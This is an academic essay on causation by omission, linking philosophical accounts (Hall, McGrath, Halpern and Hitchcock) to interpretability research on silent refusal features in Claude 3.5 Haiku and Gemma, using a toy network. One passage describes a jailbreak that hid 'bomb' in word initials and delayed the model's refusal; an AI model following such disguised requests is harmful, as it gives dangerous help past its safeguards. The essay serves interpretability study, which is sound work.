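Hall concludes that there are two kinds of causation, dependence and production. Dependence is counterfactual dependence, and it can involve omissions. Production is the relation in which one event helps to generate another, and it obeys all three principles. Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing, and the gardener's failure is a cause of the plants' death, only in the sense of dependence. Production can also occur without dependence, for instance when a backup would have brought about the same effect.

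He admits that he has no positive argument for grouping the principles in exactly this way and offers the division as a working hypothesis. He grants to those who deny that dependence is causation that production seems the more central notion, but he still counts dependence as causation because it plays the role of a cause in explanations and decisions. Dowe says much the same about quasi-causation, so the two differ mainly over whether to use the word "cause" for such cases.

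Others have also given up looking for a single causal relation. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that a theory should describe the many ways events can be connected, without assuming that one of them is *the* causal relation. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories and finds that none gives a complete reductive analysis, although some of them distinguish several useful concepts.

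Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, divides the cases differently. If A stops B before B has begun to prevent anything, A is "blocking" B and is not a cause of the outcome. Skow says the well-known theoretical arguments count only against blocking cases. This distinction separates Schaffer's examples from Hall's. The catch in the gun is already holding the spring back when someone pulls the trigger, whereas Enemy had not yet begun to attack. The familiar name in the small network is like Enemy's case, because K keeps D from ever becoming active on that prompt, so D never begins to raise R.

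Hall's second principle also has a close parallel in the network. If we remove the chat format from the prompt with the familiar name and the fact, F still raises B to 3, K still contributes −3 to D, D remains 0, and the answer is still "basketball". But the answer no longer depends on K, because without the chat format an unfamiliar name would not have activated D. Whether the familiar name made a difference therefore depends on H, which does not contribute to B or T.

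The first principle causes less trouble because D has a fixed place between K and R whether or not it is active, while a missing attack has no clear location.

### Neuron diagrams

Hall and Lewis present such cases in what philosophers call neuron diagrams. Each circle represents a neuron, and dark circles are neurons that fire. An arrow represents a stimulating connection, and a line ending in a dot represents an inhibiting one. Time runs from left to right. In a diagram of double prevention, a dark circle inhibits a second circle, which stays white, and the second has an inhibiting line to a third, which fires. Hall says the name "neuron diagram" is only picturesque, since the diagrams can represent bombers or billiard balls equally well.

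To work out what would have happened without an event, a reader of the diagrams imagines that the neuron stayed idle. Collins and colleagues note that this settles a question that is hard in real cases, namely what would have happened in the event's place. If two people had not had a particular conversation, for example, they might have had a slightly different one or sat in silence. The diagrams make omissions look simpler than they are because each neuron has only one way of not firing.

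The small network is easy to draw as a diagram in which H, K and F are dark, H stimulates D, K inhibits D, and D is white. But the diagram would leave out most of what the earlier comparisons depended on. It would not show that K outweighs H by 3 to 2, or that D has to exceed 1.5 before the answer changes. Because it would show only whether a neuron fires, it could not distinguish a D of 1 from a D of 2. Philosophers who need more detail add it to their diagrams. Hall uses "stubborn" neurons that need two signals to fire, and Collins and colleagues describe neurons that fire with different strengths and with positive or negative polarity. Even then, they have to state the rule for combining signals in words beside the diagram.

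Structural equations don't have this limitation. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, uses them to analyse such cases, but he distinguishes "deviant" from "default" values rather than events from absences. The two distinctions often coincide, but not always. Roughly, a set of variables linking a cause to an effect is self-contained if default values lead only to default values when everything outside the set is held as it actually was. In a self-contained set, dependence matches people's ordinary judgements about what caused what. Hitchcock calls dependence in other sets "parasitic" and leaves open whether it is genuine causation. He classes prevention and omission as parasitic.

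In the small network, whether K counts as a cause depends on which value of D is the default. If the default is 0, as in a neuron diagram, the path from K to the output is not self-contained. With an unfamiliar name, the default for K, the chat format would give D the deviant value 2. The answer's dependence on K is then parasitic. But the default for D within a chat could equally be taken as 2, with an apology as the default output. Default values then lead only to default values, D's fall to 0 is the deviant occurrence, and K is an ordinary cause of "basketball". The equations do not determine which description is right, but the second is closer to the one Lindsey and colleagues give of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

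### What happens to inhibition in a mechanism

Philosophers of science often define a mechanism by what it produces. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wrote in 2000 that mechanisms consist of entities and activities organised to be productive of regular changes. If "productive" has Hall's sense, this definition has trouble accounting for inhibition. An inhibitor acts on the part it inhibits, but it usually matters because of what that part then fails to do.

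The table lists four connections in the small network for the prompt that contains the familiar name and the fact. The last column shows the result of changing one value at a time while keeping the receiving unit's other inputs fixed.

| Connection | Contribution | If the sending value were different |
|---|---|---|
| F to B | 2 | With F at 0, B falls from 3 to 1 |
| H to D | 2 | With H at 0, D stays at 0 |
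| K to D | −3 | With K at 0, D rises from 0 to 2 |
| D to R | 0 | With D at 2, R rises from 0 to 4 |

If an explanation could include only connections that carried a signal and helped produce the answer, it would consist of F and B, and would correctly explain why the answer was "basketball" rather than "tennis". It could mention that K acted on D, but only as a separate fact with no bearing on the answer, because nothing passed from D to R. It would not explain why there was no apology. If the explanation may also include dependence, K and D are part of it.

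A defender of production could answer that the mechanism is the whole network, not just the part active on one prompt, and that D belongs in a description of what the network can do because it produces apologies on other prompts. This is right, but it does not explain why this prompt got no apology. To explain that, the defender has to say that D would have produced one if K had been 0, which is a claim about dependence. Dowe reaches the same point, since his definition of quasi-causation also describes the production that would have taken place.

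Production is still worth tracking. A record of dependence alone would show that F and K both mattered to the answer, but not that F contributed to the logit of "basketball" while K acted by suppressing a rival.

### A zero as a number and as an absence

D's value of 0 might seem to settle the dispute, because the computer stores it, multiplies it by 2 and adds the result to R, just as it would with a value of 2. If causes are values of variables, the relational difficulty does not arise. The potency difficulty may not arise either, since a stored zero is a definite physical state of the hardware. Dowe allows that events people think of as negative can turn out to be positive, and D's silence may be one of them.

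But some software saves time by skipping multiplications by zero. On a machine running it, nothing happens at the step from D to R, yet the network gives the same answer. By Dowe's standard, D's inactivity might then be a genuine cause on one machine and a quasi-cause on another. That may be right about the hardware, but it is irrelevant to why the network answered as it did.

It is also partly a matter of design which state of a unit is the zero. Suppose that a "can answer" unit, E, replaces D, with

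E = 2 − D  R = 4 − 2E

where D now stands only for the old formula, max(0, 2H − 3K). For the familiar name in a chat, E is 2 and R is 0. For the unknown name, E is 0 and R is 4. Every prompt gets the same logits as before. But now the familiar name activates a unit, which sends −4 to the apology logit, so the step that had carried no signal carries one.

The new design still involves prevention, since "basketball" ranks first partly because a competing output's score is low. R = 0 also isn't an absence in any useful sense, because only differences between logits matter and the apology still has a probability of 4%.

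Dependence is the same in both designs. In either one, copying in the unit's value from the unknown name turns "basketball" into an apology. Zero ablation has no effect on D but produces an apology in E. Someone who cares about production can fairly say that these are two mechanisms with the same behaviour, just as two guns with different trigger mechanisms can fire the same bullet. A researcher has to look at which units are active to tell the mechanisms apart. To find out whether a familiar name prevents the apology, she has to change the name or the unit's value and run the network again.

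## Which of countless absences explains an event

The plants would have lived if the gardener had watered them, so by the counterfactual test the gardener's failure to do so was a cause of their death. But they would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so by the same test her failure was a cause too, as was everyone else's. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) call the task of identifying which absences are explanatory the many absences problem. In their main example, some milk goes off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. It would also have stayed fresh if the Queen or some trained monkeys had put it back, but nobody would mention them when explaining why it went off.

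The problem of choosing among absences arises whether or not absences are causes. Even if omissions only explain events, as Beebee holds, the Queen's failure to water a plant explains its death just as well as the gardener's does. Laws of nature do little to narrow the choice. They imply that a plant will turn yellow without light, but people blame the lack of sunlight, not the lack of a lamp or a second sun.

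Lewis accepted all these absences as causes. For example, he said that the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive. He thought such claims were true but seldom worth saying, because they are irrelevant or already known. The philosopher Sarah McGrath objected that people think many such claims are false. When asked whether a stranger in Australia caused a plant's death by not watering it, they sincerely say no.

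A network with many inactive units has the same problem. Suppose that the small network also had a unit X, which produces an apology when a request is harmful:

X = 2G  R = 2D + 2X

where G is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise. When someone asks about the familiar name, D and X are both 0 and the network answers "basketball". Setting either unit to 2 raises R to 4 and produces an apology. The counterfactual test therefore counts the inactivity of each as a cause, and it would do the same for a thousand more units like X. Yet the familiar name had something to do with D's inactivity and nothing to do with X's.

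### A contrastive solution

Lavelle and colleagues argue that the relevant absence depends on the question. They start from Lipton's Difference Condition, but its wording covers only causes that were present in the case being explained, which rules out explaining the death of Daisy's houseplant by her not watering it. They amend the condition to also allow factors that were absent from that case but present in the contrasting one. Suppose that twin brothers, Roger and Giles, go to sea and only Roger gets scurvy. Giles ate fresh fruit and vegetables and Roger did not, so the absence of these foods from Roger's diet explains why only he got scurvy.

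They add that one can ask about either side of any contrast. If one bystander swims out to help someone in difficulty while another stays on the beach, the swimmer's confidence in the water explains why he went in, and the other's lack of it explains why he stayed. Both answers cite the same difference between the two men. Explanation by absence is therefore no stranger than explanation by presence, and potentially half of all causal explanations cite an absence.

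To find the relevant absence, one can proceed as follows:

1. Settle which alternative outcome the questioner has in mind.
2. Find out how that outcome came about in a second, actual case, or work out how it would have come about.
3. Look for something that is present in that history and missing from the history of what happened.
4. Check that supplying the missing thing would have produced the alternative outcome.

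Lavelle and colleagues call the check in step 4 a test of difference closure. A housekeeper who failed to water Daisy's plant might point out that Daisy's months of overwatering had given it botrytis, a fatal disease. If watering would not have saved the plant, his omission does not explain its death.

Step 2 rules out the Queen's absence as an explanation, because the alternative to the plant's death is its survival with Daisy looking after her house as usual, and the Queen never visits in that history either. The absence of nerve gas is ruled out earlier, because there are too many ways to die for "Why are we alive?" to suggest a definite alternative. However, if people nearby are dying of nerve gas, its absence here does explain why we are alive and they are not, unless we are immune. Lavelle and colleagues also think that the absence of a meteor strike explains our survival if a meteor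 has just narrowly missed us, even if we never noticed.

This solution depends heavily on context. When two actual cases are compared, as with the twins, both histories are real. When there is only one case, someone has to construct the other history and decide where it departs from the real one. Clover says that she forgot the milk because the phone rang with news of a job interview. The call explains the sour milk if the imagined history departs from the real one at the call, but her omission explains it if the departure comes later. Lavelle and colleagues accept both explanations and suggest that the call might be the better one.

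Much of the original problem remains, because "the plant survives" does not by itself exclude a history in which the Queen waters it. People leave her out because they already assume that the plant is Daisy's responsibility. Lavelle and colleagues grant that questioners usually rely on ordinary expectations and responsibilities, though they can set these aside and ask something unusual. They explain how a contrast selects an absence but say less about why one contrast comes to mind before another.

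The units D and X illustrate both points. If the question is why the model answered when given the familiar name but apologised when given the unknown one, the comparison is between two actual runs. D is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, while X is 0 in both, so only D's inactivity explains the contrast. If the second run is a harmful request about the familiar name, only X's inactivity explains the contrast. If someone asks "Why didn't it apologise?" with no second prompt in mind, either unit's inactivity could be the explanation.

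### McGrath's dilemma

McGrath presented the problem as a dilemma: either no omission is a cause, or far more omissions are causes than common sense allows. Suppose Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. Either man could have saved the plant by watering it. The obvious difference between them is Barry's promise, but it is hard to see how a promise could affect what kills a plant.

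She considered several ways to single out the right omission and found problems with each. One is to choose the omitted act that came closest to happening. Suppose Alice asked Larry to water her plant, and he promised to only because he likes to see plants die. A neighbour who almost walked past her window might have been far more likely to save the plant, yet Larry's omission was still a cause. Another is to choose what someone morally ought to have done, but an alarm clock that fails to ring can make a person late even though it has no moral duties. A third is to choose what it was reasonable to expect, but Larry could plant misleading evidence that Iris was going to water the plant, and this would not make Iris's omission a cause.

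McGrath's own answer relies on a broader idea of what is normal. According to *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016), she holds that an omission causes an event if and only if both occur and the omitted act is a "normal would-be preventer" of the event. An act is normal if it meets some standard in force, which can come from a promise, the design of an alarm clock, or a habit. If a man hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, but forgets once and the plant dies, his omission is a cause of its death even though he had no obligation to water it. Meeting one standard is enough, so Larry's promise counts even though he regularly breaks his promises.

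McGrath accepted that causation by omission is then partly a matter of norms. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because causation existed before people did. She replied that some standards, such as the standard that hearts should pump blood, do not depend on people. A more practical difficulty is that there are many standards. A lobster belongs on the sea floor by the standards of biology, but in the tank by those of a fish shop. If any standard will do, the theory may readmit some of the absences it was meant to exclude.

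Lavelle and colleagues also object to accounts that add a norm to the counterfactual test. They think an absence meets such a condition because it is explanatory, not the other way round. This is a fair objection if the aim is to say what explanation is. But their own account also relies on ordinary expectations to supply the contrast when nobody states one.

Norm-based accounts also handle some absences badly. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that mechanisms of double prevention are counterexamples to two influential accounts of this type. Schaffer's example of the contracting muscle suggests why. Nothing has gone wrong when the blocking protein shifts, and no obvious norm requires it to stay in place. Likewise, D should be inactive when the name is familiar, because its function is to produce apologies for unknown names. An account that counts only abnormal absences is therefore better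 at explaining failures than normal operation.

### Ranking possible states by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add normality to structural causal models. They distinguish several kinds of normality but leave open which one matters. Something can be normal because it is statistically usual, because a rule or moral principle prescribes it, or because it is how a machine or organ should function. When an unreliable alarm clock fails to ring, its silence is statistically normal and violates no moral principle, but it is still abnormal because the clock's function is to ring.

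Suppose a fault keeps D at 0 when the small network receives an unknown name in a chat, and the network guesses a sport. If most users ask about famous people, 0 is D's usual value overall. But the developers wanted an apology for this name, and D's function is to produce one. D's inactivity was then statistically normal, but abnormal by the standards of what the developers wanted and what D is for. Halpern and Hitchcock think people switch easily between these senses of "normal", for instance by using a rule about how people should behave in place of statistics about how they do behave.

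Their formal account supplements the model's equations with a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are, where a world is an assignment of values to the model's variables. Two worlds can be equally normal, and some pairs can be left unranked. The ranking does not affect what the equations imply.

To show that X = x caused an outcome, one has to find a world in which X has a different value and the outcome does not occur. Halpern and Hitchcock call this world a witness, and they add the requirement that it be at least as normal as the actual world. They also rate one cause as better than another if its most normal witness is more normal. This explains why people name only the match as the cause of a fire, even though the fire also needs oxygen. A world without oxygen is highly abnormal. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, people might well name the oxygen.

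For omissions, their example is a neighbour who does not water some flowers in hot weather. The flowers die, according to the equation

Dead = Hot × (1 − Watered)

In the actual world, Hot is 1, Watered is 0 and Dead is 1. The witness for the heat as a cause is a world with cool weather and no watering, and the witness for the omission is a world with hot weather and watering; the flowers survive in both. Halpern and Hitchcock show that different rankings of these three worlds reproduce four views that philosophers have held.

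| View of omissions | Ranking of the worlds | The neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | Cool above actual, actual above watered | Not a cause |
| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | Cool above watered, watered at least level with actual | A cause, but a much worse one than the heat |
| Genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | Cool and watered level or nearly so, both at least level with actual | As good a cause as the heat, or nearly |
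| Depends on norms (McGrath) | Watered at least level with actual only if the neighbour should have watered | A cause only if the neighbour should have watered |

All four parties in the table accept the equation and agree that watering would have saved the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the equations as objective but think the ranking can depend on context and values, and they say that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". They add that a ranking still needs reasons. For example, a lawyer who argued that a defendant had caused some harm would have to defend her assumptions about what was normal.

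But the framework does not determine which row is right. It assigns each party the ranking that yields that party's verdict, sometimes for a reason the party would not give. Beebee denies that omissions are causes because she thinks causes are events, not because she finds watering abnormal. She would say the same if the neighbour had sworn an oath to water the flowers. To reproduce her view, we would have to rank every omission as more normal than the corresponding act, whatever anyone promised. This also requires a clear line between acts and omissions, and Halpern and Hitchcock admit that there may not be one. If someone survives poison gas by holding her breath, it is unclear whether she acted or refrained from acting.

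The framework can reproduce all four views, which makes it useful for stating disagreements but does not support any of the views. It does have limits, because a ranking can only remove or grade causes that the equations already allow. If the flowers had a disease that would have killed them regardless of weather or water, no ranking could make the neighbour's omission a cause.

### How people judge omissions

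Some support for rankings comes from experiments on ordinary causal judgments. Halpern and Hitchcock describe one by Knobe and Fraser, in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who then has none left when she needs one. Professors and assistants both usually take pens, but only the assistants are allowed to. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same claim about the assistant −1.2. The rules affected people's judgments even though both acts were usual.

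Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment and found a smaller gap, with the professor rated 4.05 and the assistant 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a version where the professor also had permission, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant did the same thing as before. This fits the idea that people rate causes by comparing them.

Those studies concerned actions. Henne and colleagues ran six experiments, five of them on omissions. Three compared an omission that violated a norm with one that did not:

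- A player in an invented ball game does not warn a teammate about an opponent, who knocks the teammate out. Either the rules let the two players talk or they forbid it.
- Janet and Kate both fail to oil a machine, and it breaks down. The job is always Janet's, and Kate is either her backup or has no responsibility for it.
- In a longer version of the story about the machine, people read that Kate's omission "allowed" the breakdown. They later had to fill in the missing verb from memory.

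| Experiment | People | Measure | Norm violated | No norm violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball game | 58 | Said the omission was a cause | 72% | 24% |
| Machine | 65 | Said Kate's omission was a cause | 92% | 21% |
| Memory | 136 | Remembered "caused" instead of "allowed" | 71% | 48% |

In the second experiment, about 95% of people also named Janet's omission as a cause, whichever role Kate had. People can therefore accept two omissions as causes of one event, as McGrath's account predicts. The memory task checked that participants were not just guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear.

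The machine experiment is closest to the Queen case, because in one version nobody expected anything of Kate. The ball game is a weaker test, since in one version the rules *required* the player's silence. Henne and colleagues conclude that people don't consider an omission a cause if it violates no norm. The yes-or-no answers support this, but the memory results suggest a less sharp boundary, since almost half of the people who read that Kate had no responsibility still remembered "caused".

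Two more experiments, on 113 and 148 students, used a three-question test of how readily people correct a tempting wrong answer. High and low scorers judged omissions similarly. Students in the second experiment gave an average rating of 10.73 out of 14 to the claim that Kate's omission caused the breakdown, and 10.63 to the claim that the machine broke down because she did not oil it. Henne and colleagues take these results to count against Beebee's suggestion that people confuse causing with explaining, though they note that a failure to find a difference is limited evidence. But people who did confuse the two would probably give similar ratings too. And someone can resist tempting wrong answers without ever having thought about Beebee's distinction.

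Selecting an omission is only part of the task. Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, in *Marbles in Inaction*, point out that one must also imagine what would have happened in its place. If a motorist drives past a crashed car and the injured driver dies, it is unclear whether stopping would have helped, because the motorist might have panicked and made things worse. They propose that people imagine various ways the missing event could have gone and judge the omission a cause to the extent that the outcome would have been different:

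P(omission caused y) = P(y′ ≠ y | S, do(x′))

Here S is the actual situation, x′ is the missing event, y is the actual outcome and y′ is the outcome if x′ had occurred.

Stephan and colleagues tested the model by showing 476 people a clip in which ball B rolled through a gate or missed it while ball A stayed still. Some people judged whether B went through, or missed, because A did not hit it. Others judged how likely it was that a collision would have changed the outcome. The experiment also varied what participants expected. Some were given no expectation, some first watched four clips of collisions, and some learned that A's player wanted to help or hinder B's. The model predicted that people would agree more with the "because" statement when B went through the gate than when it missed, since it is easier to knock a ball off course than into a gate. The researchers found this difference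 in both kinds of judgment.

In *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021) report three experiments in which both the physical situation and expectations affected people's judgments. They suggest that expectations change which alternatives people imagine. A defender who wants to stop a ball will aim better than one who moves at random, so his failure to act seems more decisive. On this view, norms influence judgments at least partly through beliefs about what would have happened. According to *Much Ado About Nothing* (2021), recent psychological theories agree that people represent omissions by mental simulation but disagree about its form.

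In the small network, the model handles D's replacement value but not the choice between D and X. D is always 2 when it is active, and a value of 2 always turns "basketball" into an apology, so D's inactivity gets the maximum score of 1. X's inactivity gets the same score for the same reason. Stephan and colleagues treat the choice of omission as a separate problem.

### What such judgments are evidence for

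Henne and colleagues are drawn to the view that these judgments track causation itself. They argue that the meaning of "causation" depends partly on how people use the word, and that people use it in a way that is sensitive to norms. They also discuss the objection that the wish to blame someone may distort judgments that would otherwise be about causation alone. The memory task does not rule this out, since blaming Kate could itself lead a reader to misremember the verb. Henne's (2019) dissertation presents several normative models of causation by omission and ends with reasons to doubt such models.

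The experiments show that people do not use "cause" for every absence on which an event depends. In both versions of the machine story, the machine would have kept running if Kate had oiled it, but participants' answers changed with her responsibilities. Anyone who equates causation with dependence therefore has to explain why ordinary speakers disagree. But the results can't show that the speakers are right, or that the omissions they reject lack some physical relation that the ones they accept have. The stories specified what would have happened, so participants decided only whether to call the omission a cause.

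In Halpern and Hitchcock's terms, surveys provide evidence about the ranking and interventions provide evidence about the equations. Setting D or X to 2 shows that either unit could have produced an apology, and this result doesn't depend on how people use the word "cause". Asking users which unit they would want an explanation to mention is a different experiment, and its result could change with their expectations even if the network stayed the same.

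## Silent features in a language model's refusals and hallucinations

The "can't answer" unit D in the small network is modeled on a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, those features are silent or nearly silent, which is part of why it answers. Almost all of the model's other 30 million features are also silent on that prompt. The researchers found the ones that mattered by starting from a question that the model declined to answer.

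### The default refusal circuit

They first made an attribution graph for the question about Michael Batkin, tracing back from the first token of the apology. The graph contained two competing groups of features. One group, related to sports, raised the logits for names of sports. The other raised the logit for the start of "I apologize", and its effect was larger.

Lindsey and colleagues call the second group "can't answer" features because they are active in texts where an AI assistant disputes the premise of a question or admits that it lacks information. These features received direct input from features that are active on chat prompts in general. The researchers infer that the chat format alone activates the "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer unless something intervenes. "Unknown name" features activated them further. The "unknown name" features received input from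 the individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature for first names, which suggests that any name activates them at first.

For the question about Michael Jordan, the researchers traced back from the "can't answer" features instead of from the answer. Each of these features was inactive or less active than it had been for Batkin. Features for known entities and for questions with known answers inhibited them, and features specific to Michael Jordan activated those inhibiting features.

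This is a case of double prevention. The known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features, which would otherwise have kept the model from naming a sport. For Batkin, nothing suppresses them, and the model apologises. The model's guess of pickleball also fits this account, because without the chat format there was no default refusal to suppress.

### A wrong paper title

The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

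The model's choice of that title over another is fairly easy to explain, because Karpathy is known for his work on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in that field. It is harder to explain why the model gave a title instead of apologizing.

None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active on the question about Batson. When the researchers activated them, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became less active and the model made up a paper. Stronger activation had a larger effect. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited the known-answer and known-entity features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model refused.

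The small network behaves similarly when it receives the familiar name without the fact. If a researcher lowers K gradually from 1, D stays at 0 until K falls below 2/3, and the apology has the highest logit only once K is below 1/2. With the fact present, K has to fall below 1/6, because the apology's logit must then exceed 3 instead of 1. A weak signal of familiarity can therefore prevent an apology, especially when the fact is present.

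Two absences contributed to the wrong title. If the model had retrieved one of Karpathy's papers, it could have answered correctly, and if the "can't answer" features had been active enough, it would have output an apology. The relevant absence depends on whether the desired output was a correct answer or an admission of ignorance.

### What the interventions support

Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the two original prompts. When they activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess, instead of apologising. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These replies may be the closest equivalent to an apology that fits the prompt's one-word limit, but they are weaker evidence than a full refusal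 would be.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse, which the researchers had not expected. This result is consistent with the proposed circuit. Suppose that an "unknown name" unit in the small network adds u to D's input. On the prompt with the familiar name and the fact, the input becomes u − 1. The network produces the apology only if D exceeds 1.5, so u would have to be more than 2.5, while the chat format contributes only 2. The unit could therefore contribute to refusals on other prompts without being able to cause one here. Another possible explanation is that the real connection is weaker than the graph suggests.

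The interventions also had to be quite strong relative to the features' activations on the original prompts. Setting F to 2 in the small network showed how such values can exaggerate a unit's importance. The experiments are good evidence that the features can push the model towards or away from a refusal, but weaker evidence that the features determined whether it refused when they were at their normal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

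Ameisen and colleagues add that such tests are coarse. They usually changed several features at once, tried the intervention at different layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. Their graphs predicted an intervention's effects fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

### Known and unknown entities in other models

Some of the evidence for such a circuit predates the Claude study. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish known from unknown entities in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If the model got at least two facts about an entity right, they counted the entity as known, and if it got every fact wrong, as unknown. They discarded the rest. They then gave each feature a score:

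s = (share of known entities for which it is active) − (share of unknown entities for which it is active)

A high score marks a known-entity feature, and reversing the subtraction gives the score for an unknown-entity feature. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature ranked highly only if it scored well on every type, including songs and players. The best features were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity feature in the smaller model was active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film title "20 Angry Men".

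To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it refused without any intervention. Adding the unknown-entity direction to its activations raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the known-entity direction lowered them only slightly. Altering the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

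The added directions were about twice as large as the activations they modified, so the doubts about high intervention strengths apply here too. Removing a direction doesn't produce unusually large values, so the removal results are better evidence that the unknown-entity direction contributes to refusals in normal use.

Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player, whereas activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan. The difference may come from the models, the features or the strength of the intervention. The Gemma direction also affected fact retrieval by reducing attention to the entity's name in certain components that normally extract facts about the entity. A corresponding unit in the small network would lower F as well as raise D, so refusals in Gemma may involve more than the suppression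 of a default.

Ferrando and colleagues' scores classify entities rather than questions, so Karpathy would still count as known if a model knew several facts about him but none of his papers. In a separate experiment, they looked for features that distinguish right from wrong answers when a chat model attempts a question. For an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature scored 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The texts that activated it most strongly mentioned things that were undisclosed or still under investigation.

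### Why an attribution graph leaves them out

By default, an attribution graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience assumes only active features matter to a response, and they cite the "can't answer" features as a counterexample. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the method's inability to explain why a refusal circuit stayed off as a general shortcoming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes these graphs as showing active features and their interactions.

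Leaving a silent feature out of a graph can also remove the feature that silenced it. In the small network, K affects the output only through D. A graph for "basketball" that omits D has no path from K to the output, so pruning the graph to the features that influence the output also removes K and leaves only F. The graph for the apology includes D and the chat format but not K, because K is 0 for an unknown name. Neither graph therefore shows that K inhibits D.

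A silent feature still has an input that a researcher can analyse. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, a feature's total input is the sum of the arrows pointing to it, and the feature stays silent if this sum does not reach its threshold. For D on the familiar-name prompt, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, breaks down this total input instead of the activation, and notes that the input "remains informative even when the feature is inactive". A researcher who suspects that a particular silent feature matters can therefore find out what is keeping it silent, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Jordan. However, she has to suspect the feature first, whereas one advantage of attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for.

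Another approach is to study the weights between features across all prompts. Many of these weights are interference that plays no real part in the computation, and one way to remove them is to filter by how often two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use a related measure which, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains, gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. They warn that filtering by co-occurrence will miss connections in which one feature consistently prevents another from activating. In the small network, K and D are never active together, so such a filter would discard the connection of −3 between them. It could keep the connection from H, which would make D look like a unit that chat format activates and nothing inhibits.

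### Four ways to choose among silent features

Ameisen and colleagues describe the task as finding features that could have been active under different circumstances, and suggest two methods. The first is to compare paired prompts and look at features that are active on at least one of them, which revealed the "can't answer" features. The second is to ablate active features and look for silent ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. Either method can be used to choose which of the many silent features to mention in an explanation.

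To test the rules, suppose that the small network includes the harmful-request unit X from the earlier discussion of absences, and also a unit Y that is active when no sport has been retrieved:

Y = max(0, 1 − F)

Y has no connection to any logit. On the prompt with the familiar name and the fact, D, X and Y are all silent.

| Silent unit | Active on the unknown-name prompt | Active after one ablation | Setting it to 2 produces an apology |
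|---|---|---|---|
| D ("can't answer") | Yes | Yes, if K is set to 0 | Yes |
| X (harmful request) | No | No | Yes |
| Y (no sport retrieved) | Yes | Yes, if F is set to 0 | No |

Both of Ameisen and colleagues' methods find D and exclude X, as the contrast with the unknown name requires, but they also wrongly include Y. An intervention on the output excludes Y but includes X. A researcher therefore needs both a search and an intervention to identify D alone.

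Paired prompts can reveal only features that respond to what their author thought to vary. For example, D would not show up in a comparison of the familiar name with and without the fact. Similarly, Jordan and Karpathy would have been a poor pair for discovering the default refusal. Ferrando and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing hundreds of entities instead of two and by using the model's mistakes to identify which entities are unknown, but they still chose to vary familiarity.

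A paired prompt can help explain why an expected refusal does not occur. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to answer before it refused. The attribution graph did not show why the refusal came so late, so the researchers looked for features possibly related to harmful requests or refusals. Two were active when the model wrote "BOMB", but only at about 30% and 10% of their peak levels on a plainly worded request. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet combined the idea of a bomb with the request for instructions. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at ten times the level it later reached, the model could refuse immediately.

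The **one ablation away** rule would probably miss this case. The refusal features seem to have been quiet because they lacked an input, not because another feature was suppressing them, so there was nothing to ablate. A rule that allowed adding activations would find them, but it would also admit X on every harmless prompt, since almost any feature becomes active if a researcher adds enough of the right input.

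For direct inhibition, the rule is easy to apply. Let h be the silent feature's total input, A the strength of the arrow from one active feature, and θ the silent feature's threshold. Removing the active feature makes the silent one active if

h − A > θ

For D, this is −1 − (−3) = 2, which is above the threshold of 0. A researcher could in principle check every silent feature this way without running the model again, but the calculation leaves out any indirect effects of an ablation.

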